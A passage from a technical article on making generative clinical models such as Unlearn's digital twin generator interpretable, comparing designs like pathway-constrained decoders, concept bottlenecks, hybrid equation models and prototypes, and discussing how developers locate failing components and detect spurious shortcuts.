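*Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* (Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) partly carried out that harder test by reanalysing two earlier trials, one in ALS with about 300 patients and one in Huntington's disease with about 600. When the twins' predictions alone served as the comparison group, the estimated treatment effects were off by about 11% of a standard deviation in ALS and 14% in Huntington's disease, averaged over outcomes and trial arms. Most of the confidence intervals included zero error. These results are encouraging for the means, but they don't test the spreads or correlations, and all five authors work at Unlearn.

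There seems to be no published test of the neural Boltzmann machine on patient data by a group without ties to Unlearn. Wang, Florian and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology on reduction of treatment effect*, applied Unlearn's digital twins to an AbbVie trial with 453 patients, but several authors are from Unlearn. Unlearn's *How VectorY built interpretability into PIONEER-ALS, a 12-patient gene therapy trial* (2026) calls the ALS model "independently validated" but does not name the validator or a study.

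Reductions in trial size, which the company often cites, would be weak evidence for the architecture even if outsiders confirmed them, because they depend on how well the twin's mean predicts the outcome. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* reports that an independent method based on similar past patients, with no generative model, achieved comparable reductions. A direct test looks feasible because Lang and colleagues released code for the basic model, the 2024 paper gives the equations for the clinical one, and PRO-ACT, one of the ALS databases that Unlearn trains on, is open-access. An outside team could train the model on some PRO-ACT trials and check its spreads and correlations on the rest.

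## What other designs give a generative model readable parts?

Each network in Unlearn's neural Boltzmann machine has a specific role, but the hidden units and weights behind a forecast have no clinical names. Other designs tie latent variables to organs or gene pathways, pass everything through a layer of named concepts, build known physiological equations into the model, or describe patients by prototypes and named clinical states. Only some of the measured results for these designs come from patient data, and the rest come from faces, molecules, single cells and brain recordings.

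### Latent variables tied to genes

A variational autoencoder can have a linear decoder, *x* = *Wz* + *b*, where *z* contains the latent variables. Each entry of *W* is then the change in one measurement when one latent variable rises by 1, so a developer can read what a variable does from its column of *W*. Principal component analysis, the standard linear way to compress data, has the same advantage. Treppner and colleagues illustrate this with single-cell data by drawing each gene as an arrow whose direction and length show which way and how far a cell would move on the plot if that gene became more active.

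Because it is linear, the model can't represent interactions. In an example from the same paper, genes G1 and G3 work only when G2 is active. If cell A has G1 and G2 switched on and cell B has G1 and G3, a score that adds up the three genes is 2 for both cells, although the pathway works only in cell A.

In a *pathway-constrained* decoder, each latent variable stands for a known biological pathway and connects only to the genes that a database lists under that pathway, so it can affect only their activity. VEGA, which Seninge, Anastopoulos and colleagues described in 2021, works this way on single-cell data. The accuracy of the variables' names depends on the database. If cells vary for a reason that no listed pathway covers, training may assign that variation to the latent variable for a pathway that shares some of the genes, and the variable's name will no longer fully describe what it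 represents.

A nonlinear decoder has no column to read, so developers use *latent traversal*. They fix all but one of a patient's latent variables, move the remaining one from, say, −2 to +2, and decode at each step. If lung capacity falls steadily and nothing else changes, they call it the lung variable. The result holds only for that patient, and extreme settings can produce patients who could not exist.

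### Why unlabelled data can't settle what a latent variable means

Latent variables are *disentangled* if each one corresponds to a single underlying factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data (*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2018).

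An invented example shows why. Systemic sclerosis is an autoimmune disease that damages the skin and internal organs. Suppose it varies along two independent factors, lung damage *L* and skin damage *S*, each with a standard normal distribution. Lung capacity is 90 − 10*L* percent of normal, and a skin score is 10 + 5*S*. Now define

$$a = \frac{L+S}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad b = \frac{L-S}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The variables *a* and *b* are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that computes lung capacity as 90 − 7.1(*a* + *b*) and the skin score as 10 + 3.5(*a* − *b*) produces the same distribution of patients as the original. A patient with *L* = 2 and *S* = 0 has a lung capacity of 70% and a skin score of 10 under both decoders. But a traversal along *a* worsens the lungs and the skin together. Data from more patients wouldn't help a developer choose between the decoders, because both fit any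 number of patients equally well.

The theorem covers any set of two or more independent latent variables with a density, not only normally distributed ones. Such variables can always be remixed in infinitely many ways so that each new variable depends on every old one and their joint distribution stays the same.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods intended to disentangle latent variables. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They also found no evidence that disentangled models needed less data for later prediction tasks. Stronger penalties made the *sampled* latent variables less correlated, but with most methods the encoder's *mean* values became more correlated. This matters to anyone who reads latent variables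 off a chart, because people normally use the means as a record's coordinates.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem doesn't account for any structure real data may have, so a model might still learn the right variables in practice. That seems fair, but a developer would need labels to check whether the model had learned them.

### Clinical labels as guides

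Trottet, Schürch and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Generative Models for Disease Trajectories*, use labels during training. Their model of systemic sclerosis, built on data from 5,673 patients, reserves certain latent variables for certain medical labels, such as the severity of heart involvement. A small *guidance network* for each label has to predict it from the reserved variables alone. Training maximises

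$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z, c)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid z, c)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z \mid x, c)\,\|\,p(z \mid c)\big],$$

where *x* is the measurements, *y* the labels, and *c* the context (visit times, medication and demographics). The first term rewards rebuilding the measurements and the second rewards predicting the labels. The third keeps the encoder's distribution *q* close to the prior *p*. The encoder never receives the labels, so it can place a patient whose labels are missing.

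In the invented example, this breaks the tie by giving the mixed version a worse score. A guidance network that has to predict lung damage from one variable can do so perfectly from *L*, but *a* accounts for only half of the variance in *L*.

However, if the lungs get three latent variables, their guidance network works equally well after any remixing of the three, so only the group as a whole has a meaning. The objective also allows the skin variables to carry information about the lungs. A developer can look for this with a traversal, by moving the lung variables and checking whether the decoded skin measurements change. The labels are themselves rules about measurements (lung involvement might mean that one test exceeds a threshold or another is positive), so a guided variable is at best a smooth version of an existing definition.

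A more serious problem for simulating a patient's course is that, in the published equations, the latent variables at each future visit are independent of those at other visits, given the patient's past and context. Even if the distribution at every visit is right, a simulated patient could have badly scarred lungs in March, healthy ones in June and scarred ones again in September. Trottet and colleagues describe continuous-time priors as a straightforward extension. An earlier paper on the model, *Modeling Complex Disease Trajectories using Deep Generative Models with Semi-Supervised Latent Processes* (2023), also left simulating futures under hypothetical medications for later work.

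Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TrajSurv*, use labels more loosely. Their model predicts survival in intensive care and doesn't generate records, but a generative model could use the same idea. Training places patients with similar severity scores, and similar trends in those scores, near each other in the latent space. The latent state then moves according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = F(z)\,\frac{dX}{dt},$$

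where *X* is the patient's measurements over time. Each column of the matrix *F* is the push that a unit change in one measurement gives the latent state, so a developer can compare the push from lactate with the push from creatinine (if both are on a common scale). A distance between patients doesn't name any axis, however. Rotating the whole latent space would leave every distance unchanged.

Severity scores can also mix biology with clinicians' habits, a problem Feng and colleagues warn about. SOFA, a common severity score in intensive care, depends partly on the dose of drugs given to raise blood pressure, so a latent variable aligned with it tracks doctors' decisions as well as the patient's condition.

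### A layer of named concepts

In a *concept bottleneck generative model*, the latent vector *z* determines a set of named concepts *c*, and the decoder produces the output *x* from those concepts. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues introduced the design for images in 2024. The published tests described here used faces, birds and molecules, so the clinical example below is invented.

Suppose a generator of hospital records has a concept for kidney impairment, with one score for yes and one for no. For one simulated patient, the yes score is −1.1 and the no score is +1.1, which a softmax converts to a 10% probability of impairment. A developer swaps the two scores, raising the probability to 90%, and reruns the decoder with the other concepts unchanged. If the concept works, creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) might rise from 0.9 to 2.1, and potassium would probably rise too, while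 the patient's age stays the same.

The swap comes from *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The user doesn't have to choose how large the change should be, but the swap's effect depends on how confident the model was to begin with, so a patient at 49% moves only to 51%.

The larger problem is *leakage*, which occurs when information that belongs to a named concept, or to no concept at all, reaches the decoder by another route. A few concepts can't describe a whole face or medical record, so Kulkarni and colleagues add 40 unnamed numbers to the bottleneck. Eight yes/no concepts take up only 16 numbers, so most of the layer is unnamed. If some of the 40 also encode healthy kidneys, the decoder can leave creatinine at 0.9 despite the swap. To discourage this, Kulkarni and colleagues swap a concept during training, leave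 the unnamed numbers alone, and penalise the model if a classifier doesn't find the new concept in the output.

Leakage can also happen through the concepts themselves. In *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks*, Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026) trained bottleneck models on about 134,000 small molecules. Their concepts are chemical substructures, such as a ring of four atoms, and software can check exactly whether a molecule contains one. With ten concepts, 10,000 samples gave roughly 5,800 different valid molecules. Ten yes/no answers have only 1,024 combinations and the decoder adds no randomness, so it must be using more than those answers, perhaps the exact size of each score. Balaji and colleagues suspect leakage is a reason for their mixed results.

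The bottleneck model's predicted concepts matched the molecule in only 63% of cases, when guessing would be right about half the time. Interventions to switch on one substructure succeeded 32% of the time, against 16% for an ordinary model that takes the concepts as extra inputs. The other nine concepts kept their values only 55% of the time, against 78% for the ordinary model. Balaji and colleagues chose concepts that split the molecules fairly evenly, so two unrelated molecules would agree on about half of them. Many of the interventions may therefore have done little more than generate an unrelated molecule. With 35 concepts chosen to be uncorrelated, the bottleneck model was no better than the ordinary model even at switching on the target (14% against 15%).

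Changing one concept can fail because the resulting combination is impossible. For example, nobody has both kidney failure and normal results on every kidney function test, so a clinical model given both has to ignore some of its input. Balaji and colleagues also tried moving to the nearest combination of concepts that occurred in the training data. In the other set of 35 concepts, this raised the success rate from 18% to 32%. A clinical team could do the same, but it would then change several facts about the patient at once.

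The bottleneck did not make the generated molecules worse overall. With every set of concepts, their distribution was closer to that of real molecules (the Fréchet ChemNet distance, where lower is better, fell from 6.6 to between 4.5 and 6.1). Between 69% and 74% of the molecules were chemically valid, compared with 74% without the bottleneck.

### Adding concepts to a finished model

Training a generator from scratch around its concepts takes time and labelled data. Kulkarni and colleagues instead split a trained generator in two and insert a *concept bottleneck autoencoder* (CB-AE) between the halves. Its encoder converts the generator's internal vector *w* into concepts, and its decoder converts them back into a vector *w′* for the second half. They train only the CB-AE, using images from the generator itself and concept labels from an existing classifier.

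The inserted layer changes what the model generates, so this isn't a post-hoc explanation in the sense used here, despite the paper's title. The paper's *concept controller*, which needs less compute, comes closer. It drops the decoder and only predicts the concepts from *w*. To steer the output, it searches for a small change to *w* that flips the predicted concept, and the original generator then produces the output from the changed *w*. This lets a user steer the model, but the concepts play no part in ordinary generation.

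The results below are for StyleGAN2, a standard face generator. Steering success is the share of faces in which a separate classifier found the requested concept after steering. Image distance compares generated faces with real ones, and lower is better.

| | CB-AE, swapping scores | CB-AE, searching for a change to *w* | Concept controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering success | 40% | 62% | 68% |
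| Image distance after steering (original model: 7.66) | 9.65 | 7.67 | 7.65 |
| Training time, GPU-hours | 14 | 14 | 6 |

The version with the most readable structure had the worst images and the weakest steering. Even without an intervention, passing the faces through the CB-AE raised the distance to 9.52. Steering success also varied greatly between concepts. Swapping scores produced a smile in 66% of attempts but changed a male face to a female one in only 17%, and human raters gave broadly similar figures.

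Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their steering score doesn't show whether anything else changed, so adding a smile might also change the hair. In a patient simulator, the equivalent would be adding kidney disease and unintentionally changing the patient's sex. Label quality also matters. When a general-purpose image model supplied the labels without any training on these concepts, concept accuracy fell from 86% to 67%, and swapping succeeded half as often. Clinical concepts defined by a laboratory threshold would avoid this problem, but concepts such as "frail" or "responding to treatment" would not.

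In diffusion models, the concepts also cover only part of the generation process. The CB-AE can't recognise concepts in heavily noised images, so Kulkarni and colleagues use it only for the lowest 400 of 1,000 noise levels. Any image features determined at higher noise levels bypass the concepts.

### Known equations with a learned remainder

Pharmacologists and physiologists already have equations for some of what happens in a patient. A *hybrid* model keeps such an equation and trains a network to supply what it misses. For the concentration *C* of a drug in the blood, this could be

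$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -kC + g(C, x),$$

where *k* is the rate at which the patient clears the drug and *g* is the network, which can also use the patient's other data *x*. To generate futures, the model draws *k* and the starting concentration from distributions and solves the equation for each draw. Unlike a latent variable, *k* has units and a textbook meaning before training starts.

It can lose that meaning during training. Suppose the true process is *dC*/*dt* = −0.2*C*, with time in hours. All three of these models fit it perfectly:

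| *k* | Learned remainder *g* | Half-life implied by *k* | Total clearance rate after halving *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.5 hours | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | −0.1*C* | 6.9 hours | 0.15 |
| 0 | −0.2*C* | none | 0.20 |

In the last row, the network determines the forecast and the physiological equation has no effect. Accuracy on held-out patients can't distinguish the three models, since their forecasts are identical. But if a doctor halved *k* to simulate failing kidneys, each model would give a different forecast, and the last model's would not change from its original.

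Takeishi and Kalousis addressed the problem in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling* (2021) by penalising the influence of the learned parts during training. In the drug example, a penalty on the size of *g* would select the first row. But *k* wouldn't always be safe to read. If the patients were also on dialysis that removed a further 10% of the drug an hour, the smallest *g* would still be zero and *k* would come out as 0.3, so a reader would wrongly attribute the clearance from dialysis to the patient's own kidneys and liver.

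The clearest clinical example I would point to is *Integrating Expert ODEs into Neural ODEs* (Qian, Zame and colleagues, 2021).

A developer could detect a takeover by switching off *g* and rerunning the forecasts. The first model's forecasts would stay the same, while the drug concentration in the last model's forecasts would never fall.

Qian and colleagues applied their hybrid to intensive-care patients with COVID-19. It uses pharmacological equations for a few variables and learned equations for the rest, and links all the variables to clinical measurements. It outperformed earlier methods on simulated and real patients, especially with few training patients, as at the start of the pandemic. Known equations should help most then, because a network has little data to learn from. Takeover is still possible, since the part that links the variables to the measurements could learn to ignore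 the pharmacological ones.

### Prototypes

A *prototype* model describes each case by its resemblance to a few typical ones. Faremi, Visentin and Longo (2026), in *Interpretable EEG Microstate Discovery via Variational Deep Embedding*, built one for EEG, the recording of electrical activity from the scalp. EEG patterns tend to hold steady for around a tenth of a second before changing, and researchers sort these brief states into a handful of types. The model is a variational autoencoder whose latent space contains several bell-shaped clusters. To generate a pattern, it picks a cluster, draws a point near its centre and decodes that point. Decoding the centre gives the cluster's prototype, which can be viewed as a map of the scalp.

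With recordings from ten people, four prototypes explained 73% of the variation in the scalp maps. This figure is probably a little high, because Faremi and colleagues chose the best of 27 architectures using the same held-out data. The silhouette score was only 0.23, where 0 means overlapping clusters and 1 means perfect separation, although they call the clusters well separated.

The prototypes also overlap. In the one participant whose maps the paper shows, the absolute correlations between pairs ranged from 0.54 to 0.92, even though training heavily penalized similar prototypes. At 0.92, one map accounts for 85% of the variation in the other, and the model treats a map and its negative as the same state, so those two are close to duplicates. More prototypes explain more of the variation (80% with eleven) but separate the clusters less well. A clinical model with a "fast decliner" and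 a "slow decliner" could have the same overlap, even if their pictures looked distinct.

### A vocabulary of clinical states

In Oded and Shahar's INTERVenE, the readable parts are named clinical concepts in the input data. A rule engine first converts an admission's measurements into intervals such as "high glucose" or "falling glucose", each with a start and an end. For instance, glucose readings of 200, 220 and 150 mg/dL would start a high-glucose interval and later end it. Experts defined the vocabulary of 506 concepts for patients with diabetes. The generative version predicts the next start or end, and a set of rules prevents impossible sequences, such as normal glucose beginning while high glucose is still in progress. A clinician can read a simulated admission from beginning to end without any explanation method.

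The clinical names barely reduce accuracy. Oded and Shahar tested this on 57,078 admissions with INTERVenE's risk-only version, replacing the clinical categories with bins based only on standard deviations. Average precision, a measure suited to rare outcomes, was 0.672 with the clinical names and 0.676 without them, a difference well within the noise. The error in predicted length of stay was 44 hours with the names and 48 without. Removing the durations of the intervals lowered average precision much more, to 0.593.

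The generative version was less accurate, with an average precision of 0.588, compared with 0.627 for the best rival neural network and 0.591 for an older method that mines patterns from the same named intervals. For death, it scored 0.37, compared with 0.61 for the version that only predicts risks. Its task was harder because it had to simulate the admission before the researchers scored it. Its risk estimates come from a separate output that runs alongside the simulation, so it could produce a readable future that ends in discharge while estimating a high risk of death. Oded and Shahar report that the simulated admissions were about 90% as long as the real ones, but they did not evaluate the clinical quality of the content.

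Categories also lose information. Readings of 260 and 300 mg/dL both become severe hyperglycemia, and the model receives no interval for a measurement that has no rule. About 8% of the measurements lay close to a cutoff, where a small error can change the category. Randomly deleting a tenth of the measurements reduced the trends' agreement with the originals to 86%. Experts have to write new rules before the model can be used for another disease.

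The table compares the designs. The last column gives the kind of data behind each result, because results on faces or molecules may not carry over to patients.

| Design | What a person can read | What a person can change | What stays opaque | Accuracy lost or gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or pathway-constrained decoder | Each latent variable's effect on each gene | The activity of a pathway | The encoder, and variation outside the listed pathways | Loses interactions between genes if fully linear (single cells) |
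| Latent variables guided by labels | Which organ a group of variables describes | The severity of one organ's disease | Individual variables within a group, and the decoder | Disentangling without labels brought no saving in training data (images) |
| Concept bottleneck trained with the model | The named concepts | One concept, often with side effects | Leaked information | Better match to real data, with validity equal or up to 5 points lower (molecules) |
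| Concept bottleneck added later | The named concepts | One concept, with 40% success by swapping | The original generator and the 40 unnamed numbers | Image distance rose from 7.7 to 9.5 (faces) |
| Equation with a learned remainder | Rates and doses, if the network hasn't taken over | A clearance rate or a dose | The remainder | Better than earlier methods, mainly with few patients (intensive care) |
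| Prototypes | The decoded centre of each cluster | The choice of cluster | Differences within a cluster | Four prototypes explained 73% of the variation (EEG) |
| Named clinical states | Every input interval and simulated event | Events in the patient's history | The transformer in between | No measurable change in ranking patients, and a stay-length error 3 hours smaller (hospital records, risk-only version) |

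## How do developers find the component that is failing?

A developer who knows what each component of a model does can often narrow a fault to one or two components before changing anything. The developer first compares simulated patients with held-out real ones. If they differ, the developer works out which component could produce that difference, tests it on its own, changes it, and compares the whole model's samples with the data again. The last comparison matters because one component can improve while the model as a whole gets worse.

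Unlearn's digital twin generator is well suited to isolating a failing component because its networks have separate functions. The pairings below follow from the model's equations, not from an Unlearn protocol.

| Error in the samples | First suspect | Test of that component alone | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages too high or too low | The centre network *f* | Compare *f* with observed outcomes, without sampling | Studies that recorded a measurement differently |
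| Spread too wide or too narrow | The precision network *P*, then *W* | Compare squared errors around *f* with the predicted variance | A corrector that carries the wrong amount forward |
| Outcomes linked too weakly or too strongly | The weight network *W* | Compare errors in different outcomes at the same visit | Wrong means or wrong spreads |
| Deviations that fade too fast or too slowly | The decay terms | Compare errors at one visit with errors at the next | A lasting trait that *f* misses |
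| Errors mainly in patients with incomplete records | The imputer | Hide known values and compare them with the imputed ones | Later networks can't tell which values are guesses |
| Events too early or too late | The event network | Compare predicted and observed survival | The imputer, which supplies its inputs |

Some faults lie in the data. According to *Digital Twin Generators for Disease Modeling*, Unlearn converts vital signs taken lying down into sitting equivalents and translates scores between versions of a test. If a conversion is wrong, *f* will learn the error. Developers who find a bias only in patients from a few studies therefore have reason to check the data before the network.

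Developers can sometimes locate a fault precisely by checking how long patients' deviations from the forecast persist. The corrector carries forward part of each deviation, calculated as a fixed factor times a decay term. Suppose the model keeps 71% of a deviation after three months, 50% after six and 25% after twelve. If real patients keep 57%, 40% and 20%, every figure is 0.8 times the model's, so the decay rate is right and the fixed factor is too large. If they keep 84%, 71% and 50%, the model's decay is too fast. If they keep about 40% at every interval, *f* is probably missing some lasting trait of the patients, and adjusting the decay would only hide the omission.

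The test of the imputer does not cover every patient. According to a slide in the MRCT Center's *AI Digital Twins and Synthetic Data* (2025), Unlearn's data for Alzheimer's disease include about 15,000 people from the control arms of 36 trials, who have laboratory tests but no biomarkers, and another 20,000 from seven observational studies, who have biomarkers but no laboratory tests. If that summary is exact, developers can hide a known biomarker and compare it with the imputed value only in the observational patients. They cannot do this for the trial patients, who most resemble the people Unlearn simulates.

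### A spread that is too narrow

Suppose the ADAS-Cog scores of held-out patients at month 12 have a variance of 64, and the simulated scores have a variance of 36. A chart of standard deviations would show 8 for the real scores and 6 for the simulated ones, but it wouldn't show whether the model makes patients too similar to one another or predicts too narrow a range of outcomes for each patient.

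By the law of total variance, the model's 36 consists of 16 from differences between patients' predicted means and 20 from the spread within each patient's twin. The observed 64 is harder to split, because each real patient has only one outcome at month 12. A regression gets around this. Write *y* for the observed score and *m* for the twin's mean. Across patients, the slope of *y* on *m* is

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{Cov}(y, m)}{\text{Var}(m)}.$$

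If the slope is 1, the covariance must equal Var(*m*), which is 16. The variance of the real scores around the model's forecasts is then

$$\text{Var}(y - m) = 64 + 16 - 2 \times 16 = 48.$$

The variance is 20 in the twins and 48 in the data. The model predicts differences of the right size between patients, so the problem is the spread, and the developer should examine *P* and *W*.

A slope of 1 shows that *f* is calibrated, but not that it uses all the available information, so a better centre network might explain some of the 48. For the spread of 20 to be right, though, a perfect *f* would have to account for 44 of the 64, which means a correlation of 0.83 with the observed scores. The correlation here is 0.5, and the ranges that Unlearn reports for its key outcomes reach at most about 0.7. The spread therefore needs fixing whether or not *f* improves.

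A slope of 1.5 leads to a different diagnosis. The covariance is then 24, and *f* has shrunk the differences between patients. Increasing the spread of the predicted means by a factor of 1.5 raises their variance from 16 to 36 and leaves a variance of 28 within patients. Both parts of the model's variance are therefore too small, and *f* has the larger error. A developer should also repeat the regression within subgroups, since opposite errors in men and women can average out to a slope of 1.

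The choice of metric decides whether anyone notices the problem at all. The MRCT Center slides describe training many candidate models and picking the best on held-out metrics "like correlation and bias". In this example, the correlation is 0.5 and the bias zero whether the twins' variance is 20 or 48. Those two metrics could not distinguish a good precision network from a bad one. (The calibration checks that Unlearn also weighed in 2024 would catch the error.)

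### Repairs with side effects

Suppose the twin's variance of 20 consists of 16 from 1/*P* and 4 from one hidden unit that moves the score by 2 points in either direction. That movement is *W*/*P*, so doubling 1/*P* to 32 also doubles the movement to 4 points. The new variance is 32 + 16 = 48, as required. But the outcome's within-patient correlations with other outcomes that share the hidden unit become 29% stronger. A correct correlation of −0.30 becomes −0.39, and the developer then has to adjust *W*.

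Correlations can also mislead developers before any repair. If the ADAS-Cog has a true standard deviation of 8, a daily-living score has one of 5, and their covariance is −20, the true correlation is −20/(8 × 5), or −0.50. A model with the right covariance but a standard deviation of 6 for the ADAS-Cog gives −0.67. Developers would naturally suspect *W*, although the only error is in the standard deviation, so it makes sense to compare covariances first. The 2024 paper shows that covariances split in the same way as the variance, into a part between patients' means and a part within patients.

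*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured how repairing components affects a whole system, using one that captions photographs. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model turned the words into candidate captions, and a reranker chose one. For 1,000 images, the researchers paid crowdworkers to correct one component's output, passed the correction to the rest of the system, and had workers rate the new captions.

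Before any repair, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector improved results by 18%, correcting the language model by 3%, and correcting the reranker by 27%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. Some corrections made the captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After the computer was removed from the list, the language model gave a bear in glasses a low probability and described a person instead.

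Nushi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs components whose output a person can read and correct. A developer can replace an imputed blood test with the measured value, but nobody can look at a precision matrix and say what it should be. Held-out data can supply the correction instead. In the example above, the developer could overwrite the twins' variance of 20 with 48, simulate a trial again, and see how much of the trial-level error disappears before retraining anything.

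### How joint training hides errors

In June 2023, Unlearn, the model's developer, claimed that the simplicity of the model's parts "facilitates troubleshooting, model interpretation, and targeted improvements". Neither that post nor the 2024 paper describes a fault found this way. The closest thing in the company's papers is Lang and colleagues' finding that the weight network can take over the work of *f* and *P*, which came from modelling pictures.

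According to the same post, the most desirable arrangement is to train all the components together. This may well give the best forecasts, but it makes troubleshooting harder because each network adapts to the others' mistakes.

Take one outcome with no hidden units, and let *s* be the variance that the precision network predicts. Each patient then adds

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log s + \frac{(y-f)^2}{2s}$$

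to the training loss. For a group of patients with the same predicted variance, the best *s* is the average of (*y* − *f*)². Suppose the real variance is 25, but *f* is 5 points too high for half of the group and 5 points too low for the other half. The best *s* is then 25 + 25 = 50. The group's average is right and its spread matches the data, so both checks pass, and the model appears to be facing an unpredictable disease when it really has a poor centre network.

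The error also weakens the training signal that would correct it. Each patient contributes (*y* − *f*)/*s* to that signal, so doubling *s* halves the contribution. To find the fault, a developer has to split the group by a variable that separates the two halves, such as sex or study, and look for average errors of +5 and −5. After repairing *f*, the developer must also retrain *P*, or the twins will be twice as variable as real patients.

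The corrector can hide a bias in the predictor *g*, the part of *f* that forecasts from baseline. In training, the scores at the current visit are real. If *g* is 4 points too low at both month 6 and month 12, the corrector uses the error at month 6 and, with a decay factor of 0.5, adds 2 points to the month 12 forecast, which halves its error. In a simulation from baseline, the month 6 scores come from the model and centre on *g*, so on average there is nothing to correct and the month 12 forecast remains 4 points too low. Unlearn's extra loss term on *g* counteracts this bias, and a developer can test for it by comparing *g* alone with the data.

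Unlearn trains the imputer separately, so forecasting errors don't affect it, but the forecasting networks still train on the values it supplies. If its tau estimates are 20% too low, *f* can learn to compensate, and a better imputer would then make the forecasts worse until somebody retrained *f*. According to *Digital Twin Generators for Disease Modeling*, even the separate event network needed its share of the total loss tuned, because the shared training settings can still affect it.

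A team could test whether separate components save developers time by planting faults in a modular generator and in a single large network of similar accuracy. The team would then measure how long developers who haven't been told what the faults are take to find and repair them.

### The asthma rule

Every diagnosis so far began with a mismatch between the model and the data, but some dangerous errors produce no mismatch. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an example from a research project in the mid-1990s. The project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model, made of readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients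 with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression, judging the networks too risky for patients because nobody could tell what other patterns like the asthma one they had learned. The team could have dealt with asthma by removing that input or retraining without those patients, but the networks might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason.

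Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a different model to 14,199 of the project's patients. It predicts the probability of death *p* by adding up a separate curve for each input and ten terms for pairs of inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j r_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} r_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

This model is a predictor, not a generative model, but its structure allows a repair that most generative models don't. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not noticed. A developer can delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other terms. The curves also showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120 and that 91% had a rate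 of zero, apparently because the dataset used zero for normal.

Editing the asthma term is easier than justifying its new value. These data can't show how patients with asthma would fare without intensive care, so the new value is an expert's guess. Other inputs may also account for part of asthma's apparent protective effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining curves can change when a developer removes an input and retrains the model. Their model includes wheezing, which could account for more of that effect if asthma were removed.

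Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on how the model is used. In his slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who need to know what will happen under existing care. The model needs repair before it can guide treatment. A digital twin that stands in for a trial's control patient should likewise include the benefit of the care such patients receive, but one that helps decide who gets that care should not.

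In Unlearn's architecture, an effect like this would lie mostly in *f*, which has no asthma term to delete. A developer could find the effect by generating a patient's twin with and without asthma, but only if they thought to test for asthma.

### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

Developers often hope that post-hoc explanations will alert them to problems they hadn't thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in image classifiers. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children before puberty, so that a network meant to estimate bone age could read the tag instead. Other networks learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network as faulty if adding the signal moved more than 85% of other images into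 the class linked to that signal, and as sound if each signal moved less than 10%.

On X-rays with the tag, four attribution methods highlighted it when applied to the faulty network. Their maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. Maps for the sound network, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is much weaker evidence of a fault than it appears. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

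A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from faulty and sound networks on such images. For three of the four methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale, so the maps differed. But a developer normally has only the faulty network and can't make this comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

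The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating of the faulty model was 4. Participants who saw any of three kinds of explanation, but had no warning about shortcuts, gave it a median of 3, which is more cautious but hardly a rejection. The group that saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3. Among participants who were warned, only those who saw scores for named concepts rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2.

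*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur and colleagues, 2020) found that data scientists over-trusted and misused interpretability tools. The two tools studied were SHAP and an additive model of the kind that exposed the asthma rule, so a readable structure doesn't ensure that developers will examine a model carefully.

Opinion since then has not settled. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explainer on unknown shortcuts, and concludes in its subtitle that some of them "may be effective". But it also compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut, so it too can measure a difference without showing that a developer who has only one model would notice a problem. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, reject post-hoc explanation as a basis for users' trust but grant that its tools are useful for debugging,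 though they say this only in passing and don't test it.

Adebayo and colleagues studied only images and say that their results may not carry over to time series. Patient data should be easier in one respect, because a twin generator has only dozens of inputs and each has a name. If "study site" is among them, a SHAP chart will list it whether or not anyone suspected it. A pattern of missing values is more like the blur, because it belongs to no single input. If the model receives a flag for each missing value, a developer can test for this shortcut by flipping the flags without changing the values. A large shift in the forecast would mean that the model is using which values are missing to make its prediction.

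## Does a clinical generative model need to be interpretable?

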